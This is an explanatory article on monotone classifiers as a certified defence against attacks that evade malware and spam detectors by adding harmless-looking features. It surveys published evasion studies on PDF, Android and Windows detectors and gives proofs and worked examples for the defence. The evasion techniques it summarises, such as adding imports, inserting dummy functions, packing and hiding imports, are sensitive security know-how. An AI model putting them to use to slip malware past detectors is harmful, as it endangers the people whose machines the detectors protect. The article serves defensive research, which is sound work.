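# Monotone classifiers as certified defences against attacks that add features

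## How attackers evade malware detectors by adding content

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. Antivirus programs long recognised it by checking each file against a database of known malicious files, which misses malware that nobody has catalogued yet. Vendors have therefore added machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how malicious and harmless files tend to differ and can flag files they haven't seen before. However, an attacker can often get malware past a classifier by adding harmless-looking content to the file while leaving the malicious part unchanged. Monotone classifiers defend against this attack because their malware score never falls when a file gains a feature, so additions cannot hide a file that the classifier already detects.

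### From a file to a decision

A classifier works on a feature vector rather than the file itself. The vector is a row of numbers that a feature extractor produces by measuring a list of the file's properties. Many features are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a Windows program imports a given function (an import is an entry naming an operating-system function for the program to use). Others are counts or sizes, such as the number of pages in a PDF. The classifier computes a score from the vector, and a file counts as malware if its score is at or above a threshold. Whoever runs the detector sets the threshold. A lower one catches more malware but also flags more harmless files.

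Extractors measure a file through static or dynamic analysis. Static analysis reads the file without running it and finds features such as imports, text strings or the permissions an Android app requests. Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records what it does. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) uses both kinds. One of its static features is whether a program imports a particular library function, and one of its dynamic features is whether the program tries to read a particular file on the disk. Static analysis takes little enough computation to run on every incoming file, so it usually comes first, and most of the attacks below target static detectors.

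Researchers measure a detector by its detection rate, false positive rate and F1 score. For example, a detector might scan 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and at some threshold flag 80 of the malicious files and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. Its detection rate, also called recall, is 80%, and its false positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, is 80 out of 89, or about 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.90 × 0.80 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 0.85.

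All these numbers change with the threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A scanner that sees a million harmless files a day raises 10,000 false alarms at a false positive rate of 1%, so in practice only the far left edge of the curve is usable. A detector can have a large area under the whole curve and still detect malware poorly there.

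An attack's evasion rate is the share of previously detected files that get through after the attacker modifies them. If a detector catches 80 of 100 malicious files and the attacker modifies those 80 so that 60 get through, the evasion rate is 75% and the detection rate drops from 80% to 20%. Some papers report the evasion rate and others report the remaining detection rate, so their headline figures are not directly comparable.

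### Why attackers add

Removing content from a malicious file is risky for an attacker because the file must still work afterwards. As Incer and colleagues point out, malware normally imports a function because it uses it, so an attacker who removes the import has to find another way to get the same functionality. Adding an import that the program never uses takes almost no effort and doesn't change what the program does.

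Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to an image whose file contains extra pixels outside the cropping box. A person looking at the picture never sees those pixels, but a classifier that reads the whole file does. They also argue that attackers have little reason to take up harder methods while the easy one works, and they cite a survey in which nine out of ten works on evading PDF malware detectors used additions only. Attackers can also remove or hide features, for example by packing (compressing or encrypting a program so that static analysis sees little of it). The addition-only model covers the easy and common case, in which an attacker can add any number of features to a malicious file but cannot remove existing ones.

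### How harmless features outweigh malicious ones

Additions work because an ordinary, unconstrained classifier treats some features as evidence that a file is harmless. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features that are present. Here is an Android app with invented weights and a threshold of 2.0:

| Feature | Weight | Original app | After the additions |
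|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for permission to send text messages | +1.8 | present | present |
| Reads the phone's identification number | +1.4 | present | present |
| Has a settings screen | −0.5 | absent | present |
| Has a component for showing maps | −0.4 | absent | present |
| Has a component for crash reports | −0.4 | absent | present |
| Score | | 3.2 (flagged) | 1.9 (not flagged) |

The app still contains everything that made it suspicious. Its original score exceeded the threshold by a margin of 1.2 points, and the attacker offset that by adding three pieces of benign evidence. A file with far more malicious evidence has a wider margin and needs more additions, but it can still evade detection if the available negative weights add up to more than the margin. If the three negative weights were zero, this would be a monotone classifier in its simplest form, and nothing the attacker added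 could lower the score below 3.2.

Real detectors are often more complicated than this, but many also begin by summing over the features present. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that the first layer of an ordinary neural network over yes-or-no features adds up one list of learned numbers for each feature present, so benign features can cancel malicious ones there too. Decision trees instead split on individual features, and an added feature can send a file down a branch that ends in "harmless".

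### From spam to PDF files and Android apps

The attack is older than most machine-learning malware detection. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer has to add to a message to get it delivered. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and set both to a false positive rate of 10%. One was a naive Bayes filter, in which a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights. The other was a maximum entropy filter, which is a logistic regression.

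Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked message stood exactly 1 point above the threshold. Adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made spam easier to detect, probably because so much spam already contained them. With no access to either filter, a spammer could succeed by adding words that are frequent in ordinary English text and rare in spam, using 112 of them against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. A search that used roughly 3,000 to 4,000 test messages produced lists of 59 and 20 words.

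A filter that is more accurate when nobody is attacking can be more vulnerable to added features. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes without an attack, but its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. Adding a single well-chosen feature could move a typical spam message most of the way to the maximum entropy filter's threshold for legitimate mail.

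In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested content insertion on a malware detector that was in service. PDFrate was a website that scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the share of trees that classified the file as malicious. The researchers took 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data and inserted content that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's extractor counted. Before the attacks, 97 of the files scored 100%. Afterwards, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and how much the attacker knew. A separate analysis service confirmed that the files were still malicious.

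PDFrate outputs scores, and its designers published no threshold for them, so it has no single detection rate. Incer and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a fall in the detection rate from 100% to 33%. With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the modified files would have evaded detection in five of the six attack variants. Most of the attackers' success came from knowing the features, and those who also had the training data and the type of classifier did only somewhat better.

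The PDFrate study also shows that adding content can lower a feature's value. The researchers could alter 68 features by insertion. They could only raise 33 of these, but could move the other 35 in either direction. For example, inserting a second, shorter author name lowered the measured length of the author field, because the extractor tended to take the last one it found. A classifier whose score never falls when features rise does not protect against insertions that lower a feature.

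### Vectors and working files

An attacker can work in feature space, altering the vectors that a classifier reads, or in problem space, altering the real working files from which an extractor computes those vectors. Attacks in feature space are easy to run because they only change numbers. However, nobody can execute a feature vector, and an altered vector may correspond to no working file, as *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) explains. In one of the PDFrate attacks, for example, the algorithm that searched for a harmless-looking vector produced one with a file size of −426,760 bytes. According to *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), an attacker who edits the file itself does so without knowing exactly how the features will change.

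*DroidBreaker* (2026) describes what happens when an attacker transplants code to copy one web address from a harmless Android app into a malicious one. The transplant also brings in the whole class (a unit of program code) that contains the address, along with stand-ins for other classes that it refers to. Each of these can add features that the attacker didn't choose, and an unconstrained classifier may treat some of them as evidence that the app is malicious.

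In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) avoided most of this trouble by changing only the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its components and permissions. Adding a feature there takes one line and does not interfere with what the app does. They trained a range of neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps (5,560 of them malicious) described by 545,333 yes-or-no features. The attack was white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model and its parameters. At each step, it computed which absent manifest feature would push the network's output furthest towards "harmless" and added that feature. It repeated this up to a limit of 20 additions, compared with the 62 features that the average malicious app in the collection already has.

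The evasion rate ranged from 35% to 84% depending on the network, with 10 to 18 additions on average. The variation showed no clear relationship to the networks' size or depth. The attack algorithm worked on vectors, so applying the result to real apps depends on the argument that adding lines to the manifest is harmless. That argument seems sound for the manifest, but much less so for features that come from an app's code.

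### Additions in 2026

The approach still works. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) combined four classifiers into a detector that reads only the imports of Windows programs. They trained a generative model to choose which absent imports to add to each malicious file, without removing any. The model tried to make each file look like the category of harmless software it already resembled most, such as office tools or security tools. For comparison, the researchers also tried adding that category's most common imports, and random imports. The table gives the detection rate after these additions, averaged over 20 runs.

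| Imports added | Chosen for each file | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the attacker's choice of features matters, much as it did with the dictionary words in 2005. With 20 chosen imports, roughly two thirds of the previously detected files evaded the detector. The study's figure of 70% is higher because it includes malware that the detector missed before any attack. Results varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports.

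Dautartas and colleagues then added 50 imports to each of ten real malware files and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with about 70 antivirus engines. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, a large drop given that the model had never trained against these products. It is unclear how much of the drop the chosen imports caused, because the modification also rebuilt part of each file's structure and the test included no files with random imports for comparison.

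In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), adding two imports from harmless programs caused the detector to miss only 2.9% of malicious files, while adding two sections (blocks of code or data within a Windows program) caused it to miss 39.0%. Adding eight of each raised this to 50.8%. Two imports are far fewer than twenty, so this result does not contradict that of Dautartas and colleagues. But the detector they attacked used only imports, and one that reads more of the file may well be harder to evade with imports alone.

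Larger additions evade detection even more often. *PhantomCall* (2026) inserts dummy functions that run but have no effect, and its best variant evaded three differently built detectors in 85% to 100% of cases, at detector false positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. The attack also redirects some of the program's existing function calls, so it does slightly more than add content.

The usual defence is to retrain the classifier on examples of the attack. Lowd and Meek found that after retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, but the test messages contained words from the same kind of attack used in retraining. PDFrate's designers had proposed training on anticipated attacks. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked against exactly the attack anticipated, but that accuracy fell below 10% against a different insertion attack. Retraining against *PhantomCall*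 reduced its success rate to between 26% and 83%, depending on the detector. Grosse and colleagues tried giving the network fewer features, but with manifest features alone the evasion rate rose as high as 99%. Retraining changes which features count as benign evidence, but the classifier still uses such evidence, so an attacker can start again with a new list of additions.

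## What a monotone classifier guarantees

In a monotone classifier, no added feature can count as evidence that a file is benign, so we can prove that additions never hide a detected file. The proof is short, but it requires an exact definition of "adding" to a row of numbers.

### The definition

Suppose a detector reads three features of a Windows program: whether it imports a function for recording keystrokes, whether it imports a function for opening network connections, and how many sections it has. The vector (1, 0, 4) describes a program with the first import, without the second, and with four sections. If the program's author adds the second import and two empty sections, the vector becomes (1, 1, 6), in which no value is lower than before.

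In the coordinatewise order, x ≤ x′ means that each number in the vector x is at most the number in the same position in x′. This order leaves many pairs unranked, such as (1, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 6), because each vector is larger than the other in some position. When all the features are yes-or-no, x ≤ x′ means that the second file has every feature of the first. An addition-only attacker who starts from x can only reach vectors x′ with x ≤ x′.

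A classifier with score f is monotone if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) states the condition for a single feature, which is that raising it while all others stay fixed must never lower the score. If this holds for every feature, the classifier is monotone, because one can get from x to x′ by raising one feature at a time, and no step lowers the score. The one-feature version also lets a designer constrain only some features, which is safe as long as attackers cannot change the others.

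A single pair of feature vectors can show that a classifier isn't monotone. Chen and colleagues give the example of a detector for cryptojacking, in which a website secretly uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Their detector gave a site with one background thread a higher score than an otherwise identical site with three, so an attacker could have lowered the score by starting two threads that do nothing.

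### The proof and its consequences

Suppose the classifier detects a malicious file with vector x, so f(x) ≥ t, where t is the detection threshold. Whatever features the attacker adds, the new vector x′ satisfies x ≤ x′. Since f is monotone, f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ t, so the classifier still flags the file.

The attacker therefore cannot turn a detection into a miss, so the evasion rate is zero. The attacker also has no reason to modify a file that the classifier already misses, because additions could raise its score but never lower it. As a result, the detection rate under attack is the same as the rate without an attack.

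The guarantee holds however many features the attacker adds and whatever the attacker knows about the model. Incer and colleagues therefore allow a white-box attacker, who could look for negative weights in an unconstrained classifier but would find none in a monotone one. Herzog and colleagues ran a white-box attack that always inserted whichever piece of harmless code lowered the score most. The attack made most unconstrained detectors miss almost every sample they had previously detected, while the monotone detectors still caught all of theirs. The theorem guarantees this result for a correctly built monotone model, so the experiment tests only whether the detectors were implemented correctly.

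The protection works in one direction only, because adding features to a harmless file can still raise its score and cause a false alarm. Incer and colleagues accept this because attackers have less to gain from making harmless programs look malicious.

### Certificates that cover only small changes

Most certificates in machine learning cover only changes up to a certain size. This makes sense for images, because the altered picture usually has to look like the original to a human viewer. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change as much of it as they like, provided it still works.

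Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such certificates. The detector makes many randomly altered copies of a file, classifies each copy, and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, a small change to the file cannot overturn it, because random copies of the changed file closely resemble random copies of the original.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) applied this to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Each copy is the original program with random bytes deleted. The smoothed detector classified 91% of files correctly with a certificate against any combination of up to 128 single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions. The certificate holds with high probability, not certainty, because the vote uses only a sample of the possible copies.

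The certified radius is inherently small. If each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion and a simple majority decides, the formula of Huang and colleagues gives a radius of at most 138 bytes, even when every copy is classified as malicious. An attacker who appends a few thousand bytes far exceeds this radius. However, the certificate also covers deletions and substitutions, against which monotonicity offers no general protection.

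Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, smooth over feature vectors instead of bytes. In their worked example, the detector labels 90 of 100 altered copies malicious, which gives a certificate for changes up to a distance of about 0.23. Raising a single count by one moves the vector by 1, so the certificate does not cover even one addition unless the features are scaled down substantially. The certificate's validity is also doubtful, because its radius formula comes from a theorem about adding Gaussian noise to every feature, whereas this detector blanks out whole groups of features and adds noise to only a tenth of the rest.

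Certificates of this kind are local, so each one applies only to inputs near a particular file. Researchers usually report the share of test files that have one. Chen and colleagues argue that this share is a poor guide in security, because the files that arrive after deployment differ from those in the test set and attackers can look for a starting file that has no certificate. Monotonicity is a global property that holds for every pair of vectors, including those of malware that nobody has written yet, and the operator does not have to compute a certificate for each file.

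### The two premises

The proof so far covers vectors, but attackers modify programs. Gimenez and colleagues connect the two, starting with a threat model, which is the set of transformations available to the attacker, such as adding an import or appending a section. A program P′ is reachable from P if some sequence of these transformations turns P into P′. A detector is robust against the threat model if, whenever it flags P, it also flags every program reachable from P.

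Their Proposition 1 derives robustness from two premises:

- **Monotone feature extraction:** if P′ is reachable from P, then every feature of P′ is at least as large as the same feature of P.
- **A monotone classifier:** if no feature falls, the score does not fall.

The first premise ensures that no permitted change to the program lowers any feature's value, and the second ensures that such a change cannot lower the score. Both premises are necessary. For example, suppose a feature measures the share of digits in a program's readable text. If 100 of the 1,000 characters are digits, the value is 10%. An attacker who adds another 1,000 characters without digits lowers the value to 5% without removing anything. A monotone classifier that treats digits as suspicious may then miss the file. Gimenez and colleagues warn against histograms for this reason. In their experiments, monotone boosted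 trees on a standard feature set that includes histograms resisted attacks no better than ordinary boosted trees.

A designer can prove that a classifier is monotone from its mathematical structure, for instance by checking that a linear model has no negative weights. The premise that extraction is monotone depends on file formats, extraction software and what attackers find practical, so nobody can prove it from the model, and a new attack tool can make it false. A certificate for a monotone malware detector is therefore a proof that depends on an empirical assumption.

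Gimenez and colleagues also mention that any classifier would be robust if it used only features that an attacker cannot change at all. They reject this approach for static analysis because an attacker can alter almost every feature to some extent by padding the program with useless content.

### Whether every robust detector is monotone

Herzog and colleagues cite Gimenez and colleagues for the claim that monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient for robustness against additions. That claim is true only if one may redefine the features.

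A detector might flag every program that records keystrokes unless a trusted company has signed it. A signature lowers the score, so the detector is not monotone in the feature "signed by this company", but it is still robust because attackers cannot forge the signature. Incer and colleagues handle this case by reversing the feature, so that it is 1 when the signature is missing. The detector is monotone in the reversed feature, which an attacker can raise by removing a signature but cannot lower.

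Proposition 2 of Gimenez and colleagues generalises this. For every robust detector, there are new features, computed from the old ones, on which the detector is monotone. But the only new feature can be the detector's own score, since a classifier that returns its single input unchanged is monotone. Building this feature requires already having the robust detector, so the proposition does not help anyone find useful features.

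The proof also needs a small correction. It assumes that an attack never lowers a robust detector's score, but robustness guarantees only that a flagged file stays flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the score may fall from 0.9 to 0.7. The new feature can then fall too, so extraction is no longer monotone. Using the decision as the new feature (1 for flagged, 0 for not flagged) solves the problem, because robustness means that an attacker cannot turn a 1 into a 0.

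Some redefinitions are more informative than the detector's own output. If attackers can replace calls to one operating-system function with calls to an equivalent one, they can lower either count but not the sum of the two. Gimenez and colleagues built a system that learns combinations like this sum from examples of attacks. It protects only to the extent that the examples represent what attackers can do.

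### Why restricting the search to monotone classifiers loses nothing

The converse applies to detectors that are already robust. A more useful argument starts from any detector, however fragile, and constructs a monotone one that performs at least as well against an attacker with unlimited additions. Let f be the detector's score, and define a new score:

h(x) = the smallest value of f(x′) over all vectors x′ with x ≤ x′

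This is the score that the file would have under f after the most effective additions possible. (If there is no smallest value, the greatest lower bound takes its place.) The new score has the following properties:

1. **It is monotone.** If x ≤ y, every vector at or above y is also at or above x. So h(y) is a minimum over some of the same values as h(x), and leaving values out cannot make a minimum smaller.
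2. **It flags no more harmless files than f.** The vector x is itself one of the vectors at or above x, so h(x) is never greater than f(x). Any harmless file that h flags, f flags too.
3. **It detects exactly the malware that f detects under every addition.** The smallest value of f(x′) is at or above the threshold only if all the values are.

If some detector catches 60% of malware under attack at a false positive rate of 1%, then a monotone detector on the same features also catches 60%, with or without an attack, at a false positive rate of 1% or less. A designer who considers only monotone classifiers therefore misses no classifier that would do better under attack. This proves that a suitable monotone detector exists, but not that anyone can compute it. A file that lacks 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 vectors at or above it, far too many to check one by one.

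Economists know a reversed version of this construction. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies college applicants who have taken two admission tests and can hide the worse score. Applicants remove information instead of adding it, and they want a high result instead of a low one, so the minimum becomes a maximum. The new rule gives each applicant the best result they could have obtained by hiding scores under the old rule, so nobody gains by hiding any. This is a case of the revelation principle, which says that one can replace a rule that people game with a rule that produces the same outcomes when they are honest. All applicants try to game the rule, whereas developers of harmless programs generally don't try to evade malware detection, which is why h can have a lower false positive rate than f and not just match it.

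Krishnaswamy and colleagues also give a method for finding the best such rule when one knows how common each vector is in both classes. For malware, flagging a vector adds a penalty equal to the share of harmless files that have it, and leaving it unflagged adds a penalty equal to the share of malicious files that have it. The method finds the rule with the lowest total penalty that never flags a vector while leaving a larger one unflagged. A standard minimum-cut algorithm for networks does this efficiently relative to the number of vectors. With many features, however, the method generalises poorly because most new files have vectors that never occurred in the training data.

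### When the attacker cannot reach every larger vector

The minimum in h runs over all larger vectors, so the argument assumes that the attacker can reach all of them. If two features can never occur together in a working file, h may lose detections by guarding against an attack that cannot happen. Taking the minimum only over reachable vectors solves this, provided that reachability is transitive, meaning that an attacker who can get from x to y and from y to z can also get from x to z.

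A limit on the number of additions breaks transitivity, because two permitted steps together may exceed the limit. Suppose a detector uses one feature, the number of harmless-looking components in a file. All malware has none, all harmless files have two, and the attacker can add at most one. The rule "flag files with fewer than two" is then perfect, because malware still has at most one after the attack. No monotone rule can be perfect here, since one that flags files with none of these components must also flag files with two, which includes every harmless file.

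*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) states that the revelation principle holds in this kind of problem if and only if reachability is transitive. It also proves that when the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Whether malware authors face a meaningful limit is an empirical question. Adding an extra import takes them almost no effort, so assuming an unlimited attacker seems prudent for features of that kind.

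### An example with two features

The minimum construction does not mean that a monotone detector is good, only that nothing else on the same features is better under attack. Suppose that a detector reads one suspicious feature s and one harmless-looking feature b, and that files have them in these invented proportions:

| s | b | Share of malware | Share of harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% | 1% |
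| 1 | 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0 | 0 | 15% | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 60% |

Without an attacker, the obvious rule is to flag files that have s but not b. It detects 70% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. An attacker defeats it completely by adding b to every malicious file it would flag. The next table compares this rule with the monotone rules, except the two that flag everything or nothing.

| Flag a file if it has | Monotone | Detection, no attack | Detection under attack | False positive rate |
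|---|---|---|---|---|
| s but not b | no | 70% | 0% | 1% |
| s and b | yes | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| s | yes | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| b | yes | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| s or b | yes | 85% | 85% | 80% |

The only monotone rule worth considering is "flag if s". It detects more malware than the original rule, and its detection rate does not fall under attack, but it flags one harmless file in five.

If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1%, no useful monotone rule exists. Every rule in the table except the fragile one exceeds that limit, so the only monotone rule left is the one that never flags anything. Applying the minimum construction to "s but not b" gives the same rule, because the attacker can always reach a vector that the original rule does not flag. The operator could stay within the limit by randomly flagging one in twenty of the files with s, but this would detect only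 4% of malware.

The problem here lies in the features. Among files with s, 19 out of 20 harmless ones also have b, compared with one in eight malicious ones. The difference is large, but an attacker can remove it by adding b to malicious files. Herzog and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which malware differs from harmless files only by lacking benign evidence, and a monotone detector cannot flag it without flagging harmless files too. A different classifier on s and b would not help against this attacker. A third feature might help if, among files with s, it were common in malware and rare in harmless files.

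The comparison also depends on how many attackers adapt. If only half of the malware authors added b, the fragile rule would still detect 35% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, which may be more useful than detecting 80% at a false positive rate of 20%. The claim that monotone classifiers lose nothing assumes that everyone who can evade the detector does so.

### What the guarantee does not cover

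The proof assumes that the classifier detects the original file, so it gives no protection against malware that the classifier misses unmodified. In the example, "flag if s" misses 20% of malware, and attackers do not need to change those files. The evasion rate excludes them, so a very weak detector can have an evasion rate of zero. One monotone network that Herzog and colleagues tested lost no detections to any attack but had an F1 score of only 13%.

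The proof also fails if an attack lowers the value of a constrained feature. For example, an attacker can rewrite the malware so that it no longer needs a suspicious import, and monotonicity then allows the score to drop. Adding content can also lower a feature's value, as the extra author names did in the PDFrate attack.

Finally, the guarantee applies only to a single model with a fixed threshold. Detectors need regular replacement because their performance declines as new files appear. A monotone classifier that Incer and colleagues trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malware that arrived next, but only 44% of the malware from June 2014, when its false positive rate was more than four times as high. Even if the old and new models are both monotone, the new one may give a particular file a lower score, so a file that was detected last month can get through unmodified. Attackers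 may be able to encourage this by adding malicious features to harmless files that end up in the training data, so that those features raise the next model's score less. Incer and colleagues exclude such poisoning from their threat model, and Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity does not prevent it.

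## Choosing features that an attacker can only increase

A monotone classifier protects a detected file only if nothing the attacker does lowers a feature. The designer therefore has to judge whether an attacker can raise or lower each feature. Incer and colleagues judged about 200,000 features of Windows programs by hand and kept roughly half. Gimenez and colleagues tried a much smaller hand-picked set and a method that learns from examples of attacks.

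### An audit of 200,000 features

Incer and colleagues took over the yes-or-no features of an earlier detector, which came from VirusTotal's static analysis and sandbox runs. They assumed that an attacker will make any change that is easy and does not risk breaking the malware. Each feature then falls into one of four cases:

- **The attacker cannot easily change it.** Any classifier can use it safely.
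- **The attacker can easily turn it on but not off.** An example is an import. A monotone classifier can use it as it is.
- **The attacker can easily turn it off but not on.** An example is a signature from Microsoft. A monotone classifier can use the reversed feature, "not signed by Microsoft".
- **The attacker can easily turn it on or off.** It is unsafe, and Incer and colleagues dropped it.

They kept 8 of the 13 feature categories, one of them only in part.

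| Category | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Static imports | kept | malware normally uses what it imports |
| Imports loaded at run time | kept | same reason |
| File operations | kept | malware normally needs the files it accesses |
| Processes started, injected into or ended | kept | leaving one out may break the malware |
| Registry keys set or deleted | kept | malware may need them, for example to survive a restart |
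| Packer detection | kept | attackers who pack have a reason to |
| Digital signatures | kept | attackers cannot get a trusted company's signature |
| Results of heuristic tools | partly kept | only some fit a monotone model |
| Header metadata | dropped | easy to edit |
| Entropies, section hashes, resource lists | dropped | easy to change |
| Mutex names | dropped | easy to rename |
| Network addresses | dropped | attackers can use a proxy or move their server |
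| Sequences of Windows function calls | dropped | extra calls break up the sequences |

The registry is Windows' central store of settings. A mutex is a named lock, which some malware creates to check whether it has already infected a machine.

Adding code to a program can lower a feature even when every feature is either 0 or 1. Suppose a feature is 1 if the program calls function A and then immediately calls function B. An attacker can change the feature from 1 to 0 by inserting a harmless call between the two, although the program still makes both calls.

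### Making features monotone

Several of the kept categories were not monotone in their original form, so Incer and colleagues converted them.

A Windows program can list a library in its import table or load it while running, and an attacker can easily switch between the two methods. If each method has its own feature, switching from the import table to loading at runtime changes the features from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which lowers the first one. Incer and colleagues merged the two into one feature that is 1 if the program loads the library by either method, so the switch leaves it at 1.

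The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packer, so switching packers lowered one feature and raised another. The converted feature is 1 if any of three detection tools finds any packer.

The earlier detector also counted file operations, such as the number of files a program reads. Incer and colleagues replaced each count with a feature for each power of two, which is 1 if the count is at least that number. A program that reads 10 files has the features for 1, 2, 4 and 8, and reading 10 more adds the feature for 16 without removing any. Splitting the count into ranges would not be safe, because a program that reads 10 files could turn off a feature for "reads 8 to 15 files" by reading 10 more.

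However, Incer and colleagues' list of the most frequently used features contains names such as "FileReadCountFeature_8_16", which look like ranges. If the features are ranges, an attacker could turn them off by adding file operations, and the guarantee would not hold for the tested classifier. The names may be left over from the earlier detector, since the paper's text clearly describes thresholds.

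Reversing a signature feature works only for signers whom attackers cannot imitate, because anyone can create a new key and sign a program with it. Incer and colleagues considered only signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and checked the resulting list by hand.

### Which judgements are doubtful

Imports are easier to remove than they seem. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) examines Havoc, a toolkit for controlling compromised computers. The program that Havoc installs on a victim's machine has a nearly empty import table. It finds functions in memory while running and identifies them by hashes of their names, so the names do not appear in the file either. *Malware Classification Using Static Disassembly and Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simpler method, in which malware loads a library just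 before using it. The most informative libraries left in the import tables of that study's malware were ordinary ones such as the C runtime, which the study attributes to malware authors loading the sensitive libraries late.

Merging static and run-time imports handles late loading if the malware loads the library in the sandbox. It may not handle Havoc's method, because a program that searches memory for functions can find them without using Windows' lookup functions.

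Gimenez and colleagues point out that removing a static import requires the malware's source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. Assuming that an attacker can only add imports therefore seems reasonable for a customer with a finished program and an automatic modification tool, but not for the developer. Dautartas and colleagues note that imports consistently rank among the strongest predictors of malware, so leaving them out would weaken detection. Herzog and colleagues accept that attackers can remove or obfuscate features, but place this outside their threat model.

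The packer flag has a different problem because packing can lower other features. *Delphi Scanner* (2026), a static detector based on imports, also looks for signs of packing because packing can leave the list of imports incomplete. An attacker who packs a program may therefore raise one feature but lower many, in which case monotonicity doesn't prevent the score from falling. The sandbox used by Incer and colleagues limits this problem because a packed program unpacks itself and loads its libraries when it runs. A purely static detector doesn't have this protection. An attacker might also turn the flag off by switching to a packer that the three detection tools don't recognise. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues point out in *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* that developers of harmless software also pack their programs to protect intellectual property and prevent licence abuse, so the flag can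 contribute to false alarms.

This judgement affects the whole classifier, because the packer flag was the second most frequently used feature in its trees. The most used was a reputation score from the antivirus company Symantec, based on how many users' machines had run the program. The score seems a safer choice, since a modified file is new and nobody has run it yet.

File paths and registry keys look more doubtful. Incer and colleagues argue that malware needs the files it accesses, citing ransomware, which has to read and write most files on the disk. That argument supports counting file operations but gives little support for using individual paths. Two of the four features that improved the classifier most per use were whether a program opens "C:\Program Files\SAItest.txt" and whether it sets a registry key called "globaluserid". These look like names that a program's author chose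 and could change, which is the reason Incer and colleagues gave for dropping mutex names.

Tests can replace some of these judgements. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) does this for malicious PDF files. The method deletes one object at a time from a file and opens the result in a sandbox. If the malicious behaviour disappears, the object may be essential. The method then replaces each remaining candidate with a harmless object and tests again, which rules out more of them. This shows which parts the file needs as written, though an attacker may still be able to rewrite it to need different ones.

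### Why averages and proportions fail

The features that Incer and colleagues kept mostly record whether something is present. Many Windows detectors instead use EMBER, a public dataset and feature set that Anderson and Roth (2018) built from 1.1 million files. EMBER includes imports and counts, but also averages and proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding content.

Suppose a program has 10,000 bytes, of which 2,000 have the value 255. It also contains 40 readable strings with a total of 1,000 characters. An attacker appends 10,000 bytes that include 360 strings of five characters each. None of the appended bytes has the value 255.

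| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bytes with the value 255 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of bytes with the value 255 | 20% | 10% |
| Number of readable strings | 40 | 400 |
| Average string length | 25 | 7 |

The attacker removed nothing, and neither count fell. The share and the average fell because each divides by a total that the attacker can increase.

EMBER's byte histogram consists of 256 such shares, one for each value a byte can have. They always add up to 100%, so when one rises, at least one other must fall. No histogram can therefore be at least as large as a different one in every position. Monotonicity only restricts the scores of two vectors when one is at least as large as the other in every position, so it offers no protection to a classifier that uses only the histogram.

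Raw byte counts would solve this problem, but they grow with file size. A large harmless program has high counts for almost every byte value, so a monotone classifier that used only these counts could not score it below a small malicious program whose counts were all lower. Anderson and Roth converted the counts to shares because file size was already a separate feature.

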